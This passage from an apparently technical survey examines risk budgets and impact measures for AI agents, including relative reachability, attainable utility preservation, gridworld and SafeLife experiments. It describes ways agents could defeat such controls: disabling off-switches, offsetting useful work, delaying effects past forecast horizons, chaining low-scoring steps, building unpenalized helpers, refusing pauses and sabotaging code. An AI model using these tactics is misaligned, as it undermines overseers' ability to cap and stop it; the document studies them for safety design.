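Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, budget violations of an organisation's policies instead of a single catastrophe. Before each step, every policy j returns a number πⱼ between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the step violates it. The software combines them into

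$$v=1-\prod_j(1-\pi_j).$$

The expected sum of these scores across all the organisation's agents, taken at the final step of each task, must not exceed a budget B. If B is 0.1, the organisation tolerates an average of 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment.

If the scores were true probabilities, this would also keep the average chance of at least one violation at or below 10%. But because the cap applies to an average, quiet periods can offset busy ones.

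The product formula is also less safe than a sum, because it assumes that the policies fail independently. For two policies that each have a 0.1 chance of being violated, the formula gives 0.19, but the true chance of a violation is 0.2 if the two never happen together.

Counting only the final step can also miss risky earlier steps. One example policy scores a step by the most sensitive data the agent has touched, but only if that step sends something outside. If an agent emails a file halfway through and finishes with an internal note, its final score is 0, unless the software stopped the email.

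Kaptein and colleagues describe software whose scores measure how serious a concern is. Nobody has calibrated these scores against actual violations, so a total of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% chance of a violation. The researchers call calibration the central open problem. They also warn that an agent able to see its own scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through a series of low-scoring steps.

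### Measuring one chance in 100,000

Every guarantee for this unit depends on probabilities far smaller than ordinary testing can measure. If an action fails with probability p, the chance of N clean trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so N clean trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about that level. Confirming that an email's failure rate is below the probability the hotel assigns to it would take about 300,000 clean trials, and doing the same for a deletion would take about 3,000. The largest test suite reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) had 2,100 prompts, and passing all of them would show only that the rate is below 0.14%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) calculates that ten clean approvals, a common rule for trusting an agent, can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%.

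A precise estimate takes even more trials. According to *SCARCE* (2026), measuring a probability of 0.00001 to within 10% requires about ten million runs, which is infeasible for conversations with several turns.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a method that takes much less work for models that developers have trained to avoid a particular failure. They reverse the effect of that training and exaggerate the reversal until the failure becomes common, then count failures and extrapolate back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, they estimated rates as low as roughly 0.00001, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

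That is impressive, but a ledger needs an upper bound, and one of their estimates was only 12% of the measured rate. If the hotel's email charge were too low by the same factor, the 60 emails would really carry a risk of 0.005, more than twice the day's cap. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that related methods can go wrong when the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original produces.

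Reichherzer and colleagues tested one small model on short pieces of code with fixed prompts. An agent acts on a long history of messages and tool results that may never occur again, and the theorem requires the probability given that history. Even 300,000 clean emails would establish only an average probability over the situations in which the agent sent them.

Testing a dangerous task in stages requires fewer trials but more assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task with ten failed attempts at each step. With 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% over 169 attempts at individual steps, provided every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both results also assume that the agent's success rate at each step is no higher in deployment than in testing,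 whatever has happened earlier, which the tests can't check.

Attackers make small certificates even harder to justify. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) caps the worst outcomes of a workflow with a shared budget, measured in a scored cost instead of a probability. In tests with Llama3-70B, this defence reduced the success rate of instructions planted in the agent's data from 45.5% to 14%. If a successful attack on the hotel's agent would cause the catastrophe, then at the 14% rate a charge of 0.00001 per email would be enough only if fewer than about one email in 14,000 contained an attack.

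Asking the agent for the estimate doesn't help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one model's predicted success rate was 77%, but its actual rate was 22%. Wang suggests calibrating certificates under the same selection rules as the deployed system, and perhaps using statistical bounds that stay valid however long the run lasts. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) develops such bounds for models that continue to learn. These bounds limit the error rate among the actions an agent takes, which is much easier than limiting the chance of catastrophe to one in 100,000.

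### Losses below the threshold

A probability budget accounts for severity in its definition of a catastrophe, so nobody has to decide how many lost emails are as bad as a lost company. In an expected-harm budget, a 0.1% chance of losing a million dollars counts the same as a certain loss of 1,000 dollars. If only the million-dollar loss is defined as a catastrophe, the first uses up 0.001 of a probability budget and the second uses up none.

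A budget for the probability of catastrophe misses any harm below the threshold that defines a catastrophe. The agent could lose $900,000, or reveal one guest's diagnosis every day, without using any of the budget. An operator can also make an agent look safer by defining the catastrophe more narrowly, for instance by counting direct losses but not lawsuits.

Lowering the threshold to 10,000 dollars would cover more harms, but losses of that size are much more common, and a cap of 0.002 would probably stop most useful work. The chain could instead give smaller losses a separate budget with a higher cap. Their probabilities would also be easier to check, because smaller losses happen often enough for their frequency to be measured.

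## Impact as a change in what can still be achieved

Every budget described so far requires someone to decide in advance which effects count, such as messages, bits or staff hours. A probability budget, for example, covers only the catastrophe that the operator has defined. An impact measure is meant to cover harms that nobody thought to list. It is a formula that scores how much an agent changes the world, or changes what can be achieved in it.

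Researchers call this the side-effects problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible. The reward depends only on speed, so the agent breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path. The designer could penalize breaking vases, but that wouldn't protect other objects in the agent's way. Banning all irreversible actions would rule out too much, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

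They propose subtracting a penalty for impact from the reward. Walking around the vase takes only slightly longer, so a modest penalty is enough to protect it. The reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

### Comparing with a world where the AI stayed off

Any measure of impact needs a baseline, the course of events with which it compares the agent's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a world in which nobody had succeeded in turning the AI on. They were concerned about very powerful AIs with simple goals. An AI that wants only to filter spam, for example, could achieve this by shutting down the internet. In their proposal, the AI maximises

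$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where u is its score for the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight of the penalty.

The signal that turns on the AI passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, so that both possibilities are real. Let X be the event that the signal arrives and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The designers choose millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible combination of values for all these facts, one version of the penalty is

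$$R=\max_{V}\,\big|P(V\mid X)-P(V\mid \neg X)\big|.$$

Impact here is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of the chosen facts about the world. An AI that took over the world would change many of these facts at once, while a modest spam filter would hardly affect them.

The formula uses probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election. They count making the breakfast as low impact, despite the important outcome, because the AI could not have foreseen it.

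Taken literally, the formula misses changes that are spread over many facts. Suppose there are 1,000 independent facts, each with a 50% chance of being true, and the AI raises each chance to 60%. Every combination of facts is still very unlikely, so R stays close to zero even though the AI has influenced every fact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several other penalties. Under one of them, turning on the AI should make little expected difference to any of a large set of possible goals. Later measures develop a similar idea.

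### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by which states the agent can still reach. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$\mathrm{reach}(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

Here π is a policy, N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, reachability is the best achievable chance of ever getting from x to y.

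A simple penalty would be 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(\mathrm{reach}(s';y)-\mathrm{reach}(s;y),\,0\big),$$

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of possible states.

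This measure increases with the amount of damage, but not in proportion. Suppose each state is a list of yes/no facts, such as whether each vase is intact, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, and breaking a hundred puts almost all of them out of reach. Breaking a hundred vases therefore scores almost twice as much as breaking one.

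The order of actions also matters. If each of the hotel agent's 60 emails permanently changes one fact, the first email makes half of all states unreachable. Deleting the folder after the last email makes less than another billionth of a billionth of all states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. That would help, but someone would have to choose the weights, and a general measure was largely meant to avoid such judgments.

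### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, uses goals instead of states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a version in which the designer gives the agent its real task and a set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals, but it tracks how well it could achieve them.

For auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that goal, with later rewards discounted. Doing nothing is written ∅. The penalty for an action is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing:

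$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

To make the penalty independent of the units of reward, Turner and colleagues divide it by the total value of the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. With R(s, a) as the reward for the real task and λ as a weight, the agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

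Suppose the hotel's agent has three auxiliary goals and is considering whether to delete the folder.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after the deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm bookings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Find old contracts | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Free up storage space | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

The penalty is 0.5 if all change counts, and 0.4 if only losses count. Dividing by the total of 1.5 gives 0.33 or 0.27.

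AUP counts gains because an agent that becomes more capable can also become harder to correct. If staff are about to shut the agent down, evading the shutdown increases the value of every auxiliary goal, because the agent can't pursue any goal after a shutdown. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize the agent for this, or for giving itself an administrator's password. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people want. If the hotel's agent repairs a faulty booking system, AUP penalizes it because it can now confirm more bookings.

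The auxiliary goals don't have to include the goal the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. This can work because many kinds of damage interfere with most goals. A robot that breaks factory equipment, for example, becomes less able to make any product. In their tests, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

However, the values describe what the agent can achieve, which is only a proxy for what people can achieve. If an analyst learns that a guest has diabetes, the agent can still do almost everything it could before. The AUP penalty for the 30 answers would therefore be very small, whatever they revealed.

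### Three baselines and their incentives

The choice of baseline affects behaviour at least as much as the choice between states and goals.

| Baseline | What the measure compares with the present | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Block changes made by other people or by nature |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | Reverse a useful result after collecting the reward |
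| Inaction from the present step | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Ignore harm that doing nothing would also cause |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems in small grid environments, training each version 20 times. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a certain square, and taking the sushi does not slow it down. When the baseline was the starting state, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to remove the sushi from the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. A hotel agent with this baseline might stop guests from cancelling their bookings.

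In the other environment, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline, where the agent never acts, the vase breaks, so the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. Many versions with this baseline collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

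Comparing with inaction at the present step avoids both problems, and every penalty they tried with this baseline passed both tests. It also suits a ledger, because each action is charged once, when it happens.

Measuring impact against what would happen if the agent did nothing fails when doing nothing is itself dangerous. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car then adds nothing to the penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) adds that such an agent may conclude that the least disruptive option is to take its hands off the wheel.

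This baseline must also account for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks three steps later, the baseline by then includes the broken vase. The solution is to simulate the agent doing nothing further, once with the action and once without it.

Turner and colleagues show how much the simulation can matter, using an agent that will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal earns 1 point for each step the agent remains on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Without a simulation, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because the agent could still disable it at the second. With a simulation that runs through the shutdown, the penalty is 250. For the hotel, the simulation would need to cover at least 48 hours to account for a deletion that becomes permanent after that time.

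### From a penalty to a cap

A weighted penalty limits the total charge only if the reward is bounded. Suppose the total reward for a plan is between 0 and M, and doing nothing has no penalty. A plan with a total impact of C then scores at most

$$M-\lambda C.$$

If C is greater than M/λ, the plan's score is negative, so doing nothing scores higher. For example, if no plan can earn more than 60 points and λ is 3, the agent will never choose a plan with an expected impact above 20. Armstrong and Levinstein require a bounded task score for this reason. They also want the AI to be able to get close to the maximum easily, so that it gains little from having more impact.

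An early version of AUP used a bounded reward to set an explicit allowance. The reward for the task was between 0 and 1, and the unit was the impact of a small reference action, such as using a machine to make one paperclip. The agent maximised

$$u-\frac{1}{N I}\sum_t \text{Penalty}_t,$$

where u is the task reward, I is the impact of the reference action and N is the number of such units allowed. A plan whose penalties add up to more than NI scores below zero, so the agent does nothing instead.

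In one example, N is 1 and I is 0.5. An agent that expects people to shut it down with 95% probability would incur a penalty of 0.95 for disabling its off-switch. Even if doing so earned the full task reward, the agent's score would be 1 − 0.95/0.5 = −0.9, so it leaves the switch alone.

The design had two safeguards like those of a ledger. An agent could try to enlarge its allowance by increasing the impact of the reference action, so any action it expected to do this carried a penalty of 1.01, more than the task's maximum reward. The design also counted past penalties against the agent until the end of a fixed period. Without this rule, an agent could press a button with a penalty of 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.5, fail to get the reward, and try again indefinitely, because each new plan would start with no accumulated penalty.

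The operator would start with N at 1, raise it gradually and stop as soon as the agent did something useful. The operator therefore wouldn't need to know in advance how much impact a task requires. But nobody can tell what new plans an extra unit will allow until the agent has it. A harmful plan might need fewer units than the useful one, and an operator who is pleased with the results may be tempted to keep raising N.

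For the hotel, the reference action could be sending one routine email. Suppose that, on the scale where deleting the folder has a penalty of 0.5, an email has a penalty of 0.002 and an edit to a backed-up row has a penalty of 0.0002.

| Action | Number | Units each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a backed-up row | 120 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Email | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Deletion of the folder | 1 | 250 | 250 |
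| All writes | 181 | | 322 |

An allowance of 100 units would cover the edits and emails but not the deletion. These penalties are invented, and the hotel would find it hard to estimate real ones.

The penalty also affects the agent's behaviour below the cap. With an allowance of 100, the edits and emails lower its score by 0.72, and it will skip any email that adds less than 0.01 to the task reward. An operator who wants only a cap could record the same impact scores in a ledger and leave the agent's objective unchanged. The ledger would also be more reliable, because a bounded reward guarantees the cap only if the agent finds the best plan and predicts its impact correctly, and even then the cap applies only to expected impact.

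### Gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments, each designed to elicit a different side effect. The agent could move in four directions or wait, for up to 20 steps. Completing the task earned 1 point. They deducted 2 points for the side effect when they evaluated the agent, but did not include this deduction in the agent's reward. The main version of AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals, set λ to 0.67 and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment.

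They also changed one design choice at a time. The table shows which versions achieved the best possible outcome.

| Version | Doesn't push a crate into a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put a rescued vase back | Doesn't block a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
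| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The version of relative reachability tested here counted only losses and compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. It failed in the same two environments as the versions of AUP that made those choices. Turner and colleagues therefore expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains. In these small environments, the baseline and whether gains are counted seem to matter more than whether the measure is based on states or goals.

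The same experiments show how a bounded reward can set a cap that is too tight. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. All the auxiliary values fell to zero, which made the scaled penalty exactly 1. The reward for reaching the goal was also 1, leaving a net reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never completed the task, even if it could do so harmlessly.

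### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side effects in larger and less predictable environments. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green cells don't affect its reward.

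To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells after the agent's run with those in a simulation without the agent. The score was roughly how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. They used this measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

They first tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards where nothing changed by itself, a moderate penalty gave the best compromise, but the agents still did a lot of damage. Larger penalties made them do nothing. On boards with spawners, which continually create new cells, the penalty encouraged agents to destroy the spawners because this kept the board closer to its starting state.

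AUP did better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one auxiliary goal, because learning many random goals would have taken too long in an environment with billions of states. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make this number large. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve that goal, and 3.9 million steps training on the real task with the AUP penalty. Two of the four tasks had slightly different schedules.

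The next table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% as much | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% as much | Lower |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% as much | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as much | About the same |

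Impressively, a goal that nobody had chosen for safety reduced side effects on every task, usually without lowering the reward. But the simple penalty on changed cells prevented more damage than AUP on two of the tasks without spawners, though it earned less reward there and usually earned none near spawners.

The results also depended on the penalty's weight, λ. The researchers gradually raised λ to 0.1 during training. Raising it to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving altogether. The experiments show that AUP can lower average side effects, but they don't test a cap because the researchers didn't set a limit on total impact.

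### Tests on language-model agents

No published study appears to have measured a language-model agent's impact as a change in attainable utility, or to have capped the total. The closest is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They kept the form of AUP's penalty but replaced the attainable values with scores from other models, called overseers:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

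Here q_i is the score that overseer i gives an action, and a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the action. The software then adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where ℓ is the harm that the action caused, from 0 to 1, α is the target for average harm, and η controls the size of each adjustment. Harmful actions therefore make the agent more cautious, and harmless ones gradually relax it.

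The experiment used text adventure games from a benchmark in which human annotators had labelled unethical actions. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the five overseers ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The results for one game are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
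| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

In a second test, a coding agent worked on 300 programming tasks, sometimes with secret instructions to sabotage its work. With a target of 5%, the software accepted sabotaged work on 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55% without oversight. But the share of tasks solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%.

The method has a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on how the tasks arise, but it applies to a long-run average. If the weight starts at 0, any weight of at least W forces the agent to take the default, and the default is harmless, the average harm over the first T actions can exceed the target by up to

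$$\frac{W/\eta+1}{T}.$$

With W = 1 and η = 0.1, that is 11 percentage points over 100 actions. The software also has to find out how harmful each action was, which is difficult outside a benchmark.

A target for the average rate wouldn't protect the hotel's folder. One deletion in 611 actions is a rate of 0.16%, so a target of 1% would allow six such deletions a day. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method also no longer measures impact in general, since each overseer scores only what it is instructed to look for.

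### The missing world model

To measure attainable utility directly, one has to predict what the agent could achieve after each action. The gridworld researchers had exact models of tiny environments, but an office is far more complicated. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and if the hotel's 400 guest records each held just one yes/no entry, there would be about 10¹²⁰ states. AUP doesn't need all these comparisons, but it needs a good estimate of how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal.

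Language models could write simplified models of a situation for this purpose, but they don't yet do so reliably. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write formal models of nine simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a working model, but only 28 exactly matched the reference. The average agreement was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some mismatches may be harmless, because there can be several reasonable ways to model the same game. But leaving one important fact out of a formal model can make an impact score badly wrong. For example, if the model omits that the hotel's folder is the only copy, deleting the folder will appear to have almost no impact.

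Existing tests of side effects avoid this problem by specifying in advance what each task allows. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an unauthorised action with side effects, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. Among models that completed similar shares of their tasks, the rate of such actions differed by up to a factor of 4.7. But specifications written for 201 prepared tasks can't determine how much to deduct from an agent's budget when its requests aren't known in advance.

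Even reading can have an impact. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether language-model agents recognise when reading something will permanently remove an option they need. For instance, if opening a guest's record locked it against later changes, the hotel's 400 lookups would have an impact.

### Preserving what people can do

Other researchers measure what people can achieve, instead of using the agent's abilities as a proxy. One such measure is empowerment, the most information that someone's next n actions can carry about the state that results:

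$$\max_{p(a)}\ I(a;\,s_{t+n}\mid s_t).$$

Here I is mutual information, a is the sequence of actions, p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence, and s is the state at each time. A guest who can reliably bring about any one of 16 outcomes has 4 bits of empowerment. If an agent's action leaves only four of those outcomes available, the guest has 2 bits, and a ledger could count the 2 bits lost against the agent's budget.

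Krakovna and colleagues explain why measuring impact by empowerment would miss some harm. If an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, people may have as many possible outcomes as before, so their empowerment doesn't change. Similarly, a guest who can choose among 16 good rooms has no more empowerment than one who can choose among 16 bad ones. Relative reachability would count the good rooms as lost if the guest were left with only the bad ones.

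*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment to train coding assistants. The method teaches an assistant to complete text that is easy to predict and to stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. They each saw about 208 suggestions from the trained assistant, compared with 333 from the other. All the tests used competitive programming problems. The method is designed to increase empowerment, but it doesn't limit how much empowerment an assistant may take away.

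*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a broader measure. It starts with each person's ability to achieve each of their possible goals, then combines these abilities across goals, people and time. This too is an objective to increase rather than a cap on losses. An operator could count any fall in the combined figure against the agent's budget, but one person's gain might then cancel another's loss.

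A related paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), tested such an objective in a gridworld and discusses how the incentives it creates might lead an AI to redistribute power between people, manipulate their beliefs, or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. Refusing a pause, at least, is clearly undesirable under a budget, because a cap is of little use if the agent can refuse to stop when it reaches it.

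The hotel could try a much simpler version by listing what people must still be able to do: staff must be able to open every signed contract, guests to change their bookings, and the manager to stop the agent. Before the agent takes a risky action, software could run the action on a copy of the system and check whether each of these is still possible. This would catch the deletion of the folder without a model of the whole hotel. Someone would still have to write the list, but it would probably be shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong.

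## How a low impact score can hide a large effect

A cap on impact needs a single total for the whole day, and there are two obvious ways to calculate it. The ledger can add up the impact of each action, measured against doing nothing at that moment, or it can compare the present with a world in which the agent never acted. Actions that cancel each other out add to the first total but not to the second.

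### Path length and net change

Suppose the hotel agent's only auxiliary goal is to answer guests' questions, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. On two days, its ability to achieve this goal rises and falls in exactly the same way.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Value of the goal | Charge for the step | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.8 | | |
| Step 1 | Takes the archive of guest letters offline by mistake | Deletes the archive permanently | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
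| Step 2 | Restores part of the archive | Gives itself access to all staff email | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Step 3 | Restores the rest | Gives itself access to payment records | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The step charges add up to 1.0 on both days. Half of Monday's total comes from repairing the damage, so an agent close to its cap might have to leave the archive offline. The net change is zero on both days, even though on Tuesday the hotel lost its archive and the agent gained access to private data.

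Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that a distance closely related to the AUP penalty is a true metric, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The step charges therefore add up to at least the net change, and a cap on their sum also caps the net change. Splitting an action into smaller steps can raise the sum but can't lower it. If a booking tag changes the value by 0.01, adding and removing it 50 times adds 1.0 to the sum and leaves no net change.

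When the world also changes by itself, these results hold only if every forecast ends at the same moment, as in an early version of AUP. For a plan to open a door, cross a room and sit down, that version calculates the penalty for crossing the room by comparing two forecasts that both run to the end of the plan. In one, the agent opens the door and then waits. In the other, it opens the door, crosses the room and then waits.

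A ledger can also track net change by giving refunds. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a penalty by Griffin and colleagues that charges the agent when its distance from the baseline grows and refunds it when the distance shrinks. On Monday, the charges would be 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Without discounting, their sum depends only on how far from the baseline the agent finishes. The refunds encourage repairs, but on Tuesday the agent would get the same refunds for giving itself access to private data. A cap on this total must apply after every step, because someone may stop the agent before it repairs anything.

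### Offsetting

An agent that is compared with a world where it never acted may undo useful work, as with the rescued vase. It has an incentive to do this if it keeps its reward afterwards and undoing the work brings a smaller penalty than leaving it in place. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) objects that this also removes the incentive for useful offsetting. In its example, from Krakovna, an agent going shopping opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the impact measure forecasts delayed effects, it penalizes the agent for the vase when the door opens. Closing the door saves the vase but doesn't reduce the penalty. If the measure also counts gains, closing the door adds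 a second penalty.

Krakovna and others later proposed allowing all offsetting but rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harm that follows completion. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning rewards also has a reason to resist being shut down.

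They suggest letting the agent undo anything except the causal consequences of reaching its goal. It could then close the door, since opening it was only a means to an end, but could not put the rescued vase back in danger. This requires a causal model of the task and a definite goal, but the hotel agent, which answers emails all day, has no single goal state.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise that gives the agent an incentive to offset its recent effects but not its old ones. They point out that people may have made decisions based on an old change, so reversing it can do serious harm. For example, the hotel agent might cancel a month-old room upgrade to lower its score after the guest has already invited family to stay. A ledger could give back budget for repairs made within the hour and count any later reversal as a new action that uses budget of its own.

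### Effects after the forecast ends

A charge calculated before an action can include only the effects that the software predicts. Turner and colleagues tested a version of AUP that learned by trial and error without simulating later steps, and it failed the off-switch test.

Longer forecasts need an assumption about what the agent does next. Turner and colleagues assume that it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that, in such a forecast, a robot that has jumped can't prepare to land. If the hotel agent replaces a price list by deleting the old one and then uploading a new one, the forecast after the first step shows a hotel with no prices, so that step would count far too much against the budget.

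Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's actual policy in the forecast instead. But Naiff and Goel observe that evaluating a whole policy over a fixed period amounts to comparing it with inaction from the start of that period. This brings back the agent's incentive to offset its effects within the period, and effects after the period still aren't counted.

Any fixed horizon also lets the agent lower its score by delaying effects. If forecasts cover 48 hours, the agent could write a script that emails every past guest three days later, and writing it would add nothing to the impact score. Turner identified this tactic in an early account of AUP, along with taking early steps to reduce a later penalty, and proposed heavily penalizing any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects of completing its task. This would catch steps that serve only to lower the score, provided the software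 can judge actions in small enough pieces. It might not catch the delayed emails if sending them helps complete the task.

### A helper outside the measure

AUP measures what one agent can achieve, so it may not cover a second agent. This is roughly Armstrong's argument, which Naiff and Goel summarise.

1. The penalty depends on how well the first agent could pursue each auxiliary goal.
2. A helper's abilities count only as far as they change the first agent's own prospects.
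3. The first agent can build a helper that doesn't take its orders, and can do so without changing those prospects.
4. Once the helper is running, the first agent does nothing, so comparing its actions with inaction gives a penalty of zero.

The helper can then do things for which the first agent would have been penalized.

Armstrong illustrates this with a gridworld where an agent earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The auxiliary goal is for a robot to reach a red button, which is eight moves away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of that goal is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. One version of the measure compares this value with what it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, and penalizes only increases. The agent must therefore stay at least eight moves from the red button to avoid a penalty. Its route to the blue button then takes 28 moves, while a helper could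 go straight there in nine. When the helper passes the red button, the first agent is still eight moves away, so its score doesn't change. Building the helper saves time if the building takes fewer than 19 moves.

Two limits remain with this baseline. First, the helper can gain the ability to press the red button but can't use it without a penalty. If the helper were about to press the button, the first agent could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, which would raise the first agent's score. Second, the first agent is still penalized for losing abilities, such as the ability to reach the red button if it gave the helper its only pair of legs. When the baseline is inaction at the present step, the fourth premise removes both limits.

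Turner originally expected that an agent's impact score would be about as high for creating a powerful successor as for becoming powerful itself. The gridworld shows that the score for creating a successor may be much lower. One reply is that the third premise is harder to satisfy with many auxiliary goals, because the helper must leave the first agent's prospects unchanged for all of them. But a helper can be worth building even if it reduces the penalty without eliminating it.

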